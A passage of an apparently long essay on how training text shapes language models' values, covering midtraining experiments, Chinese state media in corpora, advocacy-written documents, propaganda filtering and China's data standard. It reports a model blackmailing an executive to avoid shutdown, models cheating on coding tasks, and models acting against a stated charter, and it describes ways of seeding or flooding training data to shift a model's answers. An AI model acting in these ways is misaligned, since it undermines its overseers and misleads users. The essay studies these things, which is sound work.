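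Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested earlier training against later training in models with up to 110 billion weights. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading ships. A charter gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, while a dispatcher maximising profit picks the cheapest crew. The largest model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

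When the team tested it on cases where the charter and profit pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change.

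The charter's influence was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 favored one motive over the other. Still, real post-training data probably contains many such accidental hints, and developers can't check every example for them.

In the same experiments, Baines and colleagues tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The largest model followed those clauses in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The benefit shrank when they also replaced the worked examples of these clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions. In another model, reading the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points after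 a form of reinforcement learning. Some models quoted the charter while reasoning about which crew to send, then chose the cheapest one anyway.

### Two companies, two results

In March 2026 OpenAI tried Tice's documents on a much more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of that model. One was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. OpenAI then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

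On Tice's own multiple-choice questions, the three versions differed as expected, though by less than in the original experiment. In conversation, the version trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, the researchers found no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped in conversation by making the model more familiar with misaligned AI, in which case it mattered little whether the AI in them behaved well.

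Anthropic got a more favourable result with its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which a model finds out from a company's emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model blackmailed him 65% of the time without extra training documents, and 19% of the time after training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AI behaving admirably. In a separate test with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

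The same team offers an explanation for the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools. In a situation this training had not covered, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, probably in part from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

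Anthropic tested its own product with its own scenarios, and outsiders can't repeat the work without its models and data. But whether a model resorts to blackmail in a simulated office is better evidence of how it behaves than which of two labelled options it chooses.

### Why the experiments disagree

Model size doesn't explain the conflicting results. OpenAI found almost no lasting effect and Anthropic found a large one, both in models far more capable than Tice's. Minder found a larger effect in the larger of two models, but both were small. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of frontier models trained on different text from the start of pretraining.

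The type of value better explains whether the effect of pretraining survives later training. Supervised fine-tuning usually includes many answers on subjects like immigration, so it can quickly replace the model's earlier stance on them, but it may include nothing about an AI that discovers a plan to shut it down. Most of these findings fit Kutasov's account, in which pretraining determines the model's default behavior in situations that later training doesn't cover. In Tice's experiment, for example, the safety examples did not cover the situations in the test, and the effect of pretraining survived.

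*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already distinguish internally between moral concepts such as fairness and loyalty, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens these distinctions without creating them. However, a model can represent loyalty without giving it much weight in its choices.

The effects of pretraining text also seem to last better when post-training agrees with it. Anthropic gave its models documents about the character it wanted them to have, then trained them towards the same character. OpenAI's reasoning training had no such connection with the stories. In Minder's experiment, the early comments reduced risky choices only if the post-training examples used the same style of reflection. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values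 if they are first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Earlier text can thus affect what a model learns from later examples, provided that those examples can be interpreted in more than one way.

Some effects of pretraining appear only after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining for a model with 1 billion weights. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the two versions refused harmful requests about equally often. After preference training meant to make both more helpful, the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web-text version and by 24 in the other.

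The safety text had to come last, because the protection largely disappeared when the researchers put ordinary web text after it. General writing about how AI ought to behave did little. The 500 million tokens of safety text preserved about 9 points of refusal when they equalled about 1% of the text the model had already trained on, but only half a point when they equalled about 0.01%. Refusal is a crude measure of values, though, because the version with the safety text also refused more harmless requests.

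For a run the size of Olmo 3's, a supplier would need about 55 billion tokens to match the 1% that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining, or 1 billion to match that share in midtraining alone. Both amounts are far more than most outsiders could write by hand, but language models can produce that much text quickly.

### What withholding can change

Someone who can only withhold text is in a weak position to change a model's values. Suppose a corpus contains 600 documents in favour of accepting more refugees and 400 against. Under the formula that Ceron and colleagues use, its stance is (600 − 400) / 1,000, or 0.20. If a refugee charity opts out and withdraws 10 favourable documents, the stance falls to 0.19. If the charity persuades other sympathetic sites to join it, and half of the favourable documents are withdrawn in total, the stance falls to −0.14, which favours the charity's opponents.

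Withholding text would shift the corpus in the charity's favour only if the charity controlled its opponents' text and could withhold that. Publishing 100 new favourable documents would raise the corpus's stance from 0.20 to 0.27 without anyone else's cooperation, if the crawler collected them and the filters kept them. Neither approach guarantees a matching change in the model, because post-training could still replace the stance it learned.

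Filtering improved the choices of Tice's model, but individual writers can't get the same effect by withholding their work. The researchers removed almost everything about AI, whoever had written it, and only a developer can do that to a whole corpus. A novelist who worries that her story about a treacherous computer will teach models to betray people could block crawlers, but the models would still be trained on countless similar stories. She probably has little reason to worry. A model that the researchers trained on millions of documents about misbehaving AI was still more aligned than the ordinary one after post-training, and OpenAI found no consistent harm from such text.

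Withholding a text can still keep it out of the training data, which is all that the clan with the winter story asked for. It works poorly for a clan that also wants models to treat its people with respect, because other people's accounts of them would remain in the data.

A website's opt-out cannot affect the example answers that shaped opinions in Bhatia's experiments, because those answers did not come from web crawls. A ChatGPT user can keep her own conversations out of post-training, but that removes only a few examples from a very large set and gives her no say over how the company's writers answer questions about refugees.

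An outsider who wants to influence a model's values can therefore gain more by supplying text than by withholding it, especially on subjects that post-training barely covers. Researchers have begun to test this with state media, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests it with text about animal welfare.

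## Outsiders who supply or screen text to change what models say

The Chinese state is the best-documented outside supplier of training text, though it may never have intended to be one. Officials script news stories for Chinese readers, newspapers run them, other websites copy them, and crawlers collect the text. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text into training corpora and models in six linked studies, which *Nature* published in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*.

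### From scripted news to a model's answers

The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They found it in about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned a given political leader or institution, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

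Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that excluded China's official outlets would still collect most of this wording from other sources.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so in the second study the team looked for signs of memorisation. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's articles and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The companies had probably trained them on the state's text, directly or through copies.

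For the third study, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all three on the same English instructions and asked them 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

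When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy. After training on 64,000 ordinary web pages instead, it still described China as an autocracy.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed what a model learned, so it is the best evidence that such text can cause a slant. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in commercial models. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The researchers also trained Llama on the articles last, when training text tends to have the most influence. The 6,400 articles would be 0.003% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, so they might have no noticeable effect if a developer mixed them into a full corpus.

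### One question in two languages

A model that receives a question in Chinese relies more on what it learned from Chinese text. In the fourth study, the team put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When the team used language models as judges, it found larger gaps in larger models, with 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The fifth study used questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and produced the same pattern.

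The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English ones were more favourable.

These comparisons between languages cannot isolate the effect of state articles. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, and censors delete criticism as well as promoting praise. Countries without a free press also differ from others in wealth and in how much text they put online. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains their combined results. Their case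 is good for China, where they found the same wording in newspapers, a corpus and models' output, but weaker for the other countries.

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". One of *Nature*'s reviewers considered the result "largely anticipated", since models are known to pick up biases from their training text. They ran the main audits between late 2023 and early 2025, and repeated three of the studies with models current in 2026. A developer could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it, but the state's text would still have shaped the model.

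### Text written for a cause

Animal advocates have deliberately supplied text, though only to their own copies of a small model. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar documents. The documents portrayed attention to animals' welfare as leading to better results. One was a grant proposal to test whether pheromone diffusers calm cats in animal hospitals. The documents never told the reader to care about animals, because the group wanted the model to learn such concern as part of doing a job well.

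The group trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. It then asked both models 26 test questions, such as how a city could relocate the foxes living in a park. A language model graded the answers on criteria such as whether they suggested less harmful options. To see how long the effect would last, the group then trained both models on ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

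| Later training on unrelated examples | Score of the model trained on documents | Score of the model trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first model lost most of its lead within 2,500 examples, and the final difference could easily be due to chance. The early lead may also be partly due to the amount of text, since the documents provided about 27 times as many tokens about animals as the questions and answers did.

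Both models in the last row had trained on some animal text, so that row does not show that the text had stopped working. In a separate comparison, the control was a model trained on documents about urban density. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. The first model also showed more compassion towards people, although its documents had not mentioned them. Commercial post-training uses far more than 5,000 examples, so these results give little idea of how much of the effect would remain in a finished product.

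The documents may also have had effects the group did not intend. The model trained on them gave less practical advice than the control. In some answers it also seemed to defer less to people's instructions, although a standard test of whether it accepts correction showed no change. A supplier who wants to change one value should therefore test for changes in others.

The group does not expect AI companies to use these particular documents. It hopes the results will encourage companies to write better ones themselves.

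### How a Latvian developer screened out propaganda

Investigators cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, and concluded that its main aim was apparently to flood the training data of language models. Another group's audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. The audit does not establish that the articles changed any model's weights, because a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a story without having trained on it.

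Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights that covers 34 European languages. They knew of no developer that had done this before. They first removed websites on several blocklists, including outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used software to sort that text into 200 topics and dropped the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

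Latvia's list was not designed for AI. Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the country's parliament, the Saeima (2022), authorised the regulator to restrict access within Latvia to websites that threaten national security or public order. The total had reached 413 sites by August 2025, according to European Pravda's *Latvia blocks ten more websites spreading Russian propaganda* (2025). (European Pravda is a Ukrainian news site unrelated to the Pravda network.)

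Some of these sites are not news outlets. European Pravda's *Latvia blocks access to number of Russian websites* (2025) mentions the official portal of the Krasnodar administration in southern Russia and the website of a children's centre, which the regulator found to be spreading false claims about the war. A developer that filters its training data with the whole list also loses everything else on such sites. The restrictions also expire, though Bondarev's *Amendment to the Electronic Mass Media Law permits renewal of website access* (2026) reports that since June 2026 the regulator can renew them early. If a restriction lapses, people in Latvia can read the site again, but a model trained on filtered data during the block will not have learned from it.

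Bergmanis and colleagues describe compliance with these restrictions as a legal obligation. This is doubtful for the Latvian list, because a power to block access to a website does not obviously include a power to ban training on an old copy of it. The topic filter was their own choice, and it was crude. A Russian journalist in exile who writes against the war uses many of the same keywords as a propagandist, so the filter may have removed the work of both. The team tested the model's grammar, reading comprehension, exam knowledge and translation, but none of these tests would show whether its answers about Ukraine had changed.

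### China's rules on training data

China regulates the content of training data directly. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, has applied to generative AI services offered to the public since November 2025. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. The provider must check again after collection and then filter everything it keeps.

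The 5% limit applies to each source, not to the corpus as a whole. If 6 of 100 sampled articles from a newspaper break the rules, the provider must leave out the entire newspaper, including its recipes and football reports. If only 4 do, the provider can use the newspaper after filtering.

The standard lists 29 kinds of unacceptable content, including discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. To check the filtered data, evaluators can examine at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of them must be acceptable.

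The rules also require a provider that uses foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but they don't specify the proportions. At least 90% of the finished model's sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. The suggested tests include at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass them by making its model refuse every political question.

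The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as recommended, but officials can use it when they register AI services, which gives developers a strong reason to comply. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter rules are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

A companion standard covers pretraining data in more detail. Its draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), would have developers keep a record of the web pages they collect. The small Welsh-language newspaper could use such a record to check whether a developer had taken its report, but the draft describes the record as something for evaluators to inspect.

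A government that controls developers has less need to influence models through the open web. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. They made this comparison before the standard took effect, and they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from DeepSeek's pretraining text and how much from its post-training.

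### What communities, publishers and trusts could ask for

Other outsiders could offer text, set conditions on how heavily it is weighted in the training data, or review the finished model. Publishers already supply text under licences, but no data trust appears to have done so for pretraining.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence if it produces a lot of text on a subject and phrases its main ideas consistently. It also helps to write in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. A Māori or Welsh trust meets the language condition far better than an English newspaper does. The 6,400 articles that changed Llama's answers would equal nearly 4% of the 167,000 Māori pages in the non-English counterpart of FineWeb.

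An institution can have a language to itself and still have little influence, though. Waight and colleagues asked models in 56 languages at what age children should receive various vaccine doses. The models most often gave the American schedule. For countries with a different schedule, they estimated that GPT-4o would give the correct local age 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and about 17% of the time if 98% did. Health ministries seem to have some influence on what models learn in their own languages, but American text usually has more.

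Developers would find it technically easy to meet conditions on how much weight particular text gets in training. Bergmanis and colleagues used text in smaller languages up to two and a half times, which turned 9.8 billion Latvian tokens into 22.9 billion. They also gave languages roughly equal shares in the last quarter of training. Tilde made these choices for its own model. A Welsh trust could ask a developer to do the same with the trust's text, but it would need access to the developer's records to check that the developer had complied. No publicly known publisher deal includes such a condition, and China's rule on combining domestic and foreign data is too vague to serve as a model for one.

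China's method of reviewing models would be more useful to a community, even one that rejects its political content. A Cree nation could write 500 questions about its treaties, place names and grammar and require a model to answer 90% of them correctly. It could also list ceremonies that the model should decline to describe, and add questions when its members noticed new mistakes. Te Hiku's specialists already review their own speech models, but no community, publisher or trust appears to have secured a comparable review of a large company's general-purpose model.

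A group could also test its text before offering it. Like the animal advocates, it could train a small open model on a few thousand documents and see which answers changed. Evidence of better answers about the group's language or history would give a developer a reason to agree to its conditions.

### Participation or manipulation?

Anyone who publishes online may be supplying text to a pretraining corpus, and many writers hope to persuade. Suppose a refugee charity posts accurate reports on its own website under its own name, and a crawler collects them. The charity has taken part in public debate in the usual way, even if it hoped that models would be trained on them. If it posts the reports on 500 websites under invented names, it makes one organisation's view look like the view of many. If it makes up a study, it deceives people whether or not a model is ever trained on it.

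Waight and colleagues argue that a model can make a government's message seem like objective information, and this problem applies even to the honest charity. Readers of the *People's Daily* can see who publishes it and discount its claims accordingly, but someone who asks a chatbot about China's political system gets an answer in a neutral tone, with no sign of which articles influenced it.

The animal experiment is closer to the made-up study. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the group instructed Gemini to mention "Recent Berkeley research" on empathy in AI systems and to include "realistic statistics", which Gemini presumably invented. The group found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective. It published its methods and data, so it did not deceive any developer. AI companies also already train on many invented conversations. But a model trained on such documents could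 give a farmer false figures about the benefits of better animal welfare.

The group also argues that a text can influence a model even if it is obviously synthetic. If so, a supplier could label its documents as fiction and leave out the false research, and the documents might lose little of their effect.

Disclosure would settle part of this dispute. A developer that knows who supplied a text can refuse it or give it less weight, and people who disagree can offer text of their own. Developers are a long way from disclosing this much, and even full openness would not make a supplier's values acceptable to everyone. A livestock farmer might object to a model that keeps bringing up animal welfare even if the developer's website explained why. *Alignment midtraining for animals* calls for disclosure and for involving many interested groups in deciding which values to encode, and farmers would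 have as good a claim to take part as animal charities.

Screening is easier to defend when people can see what is on a list and challenge it. The EU named the outlets it sanctioned, and its General Court upheld the measure. China's rule against harming the national image gives officials much more discretion and could cover accurate reporting. People who dislike Tilde's choices can also use another model, whereas China's standard is meant to apply to every provider that serves the public there.

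### Why well-resourced suppliers have an advantage

Text can now be written quickly. Gemini produced the animal documents in about two hours. Getting a large amount of text into developers' corpora is harder, because they discard duplicates and pages that look like spam. Governments and large companies have a better chance than a charity or a small Indigenous nation because they have more established websites.

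Authoritarian governments have further advantages, as Waight and colleagues point out. They can coordinate what many outlets publish and silence critics, and their outlets can afford to go without paywalls. Independent newspapers need income, so many charge readers and block AI crawlers. If developers began accepting conditions on supplied text, a ministry could offer an entire national archive at no charge, provided the developer gave it extra weight in training. A developer short of text in that language would be tempted to agree.

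Developers could reduce this advantage by limiting how much any one supplier contributes on a subject. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about a small country's government, 900 of them from its ministries. To limit the ministries' share to half, the developer would keep only 100 of their documents alongside the 100 from other sources. The developer would lose 800 documents about the government but could still use the ministries' writing on other subjects to teach the model the country's language.

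Such a limit would not work well if the developer identified suppliers only by their web addresses, because most of the Chinese state wording in CulturaX was on sites other than known government and news outlets. Comparing the wording with the original articles, as Waight and colleagues did, would catch more of it, but the developer would first need a collection of those articles.
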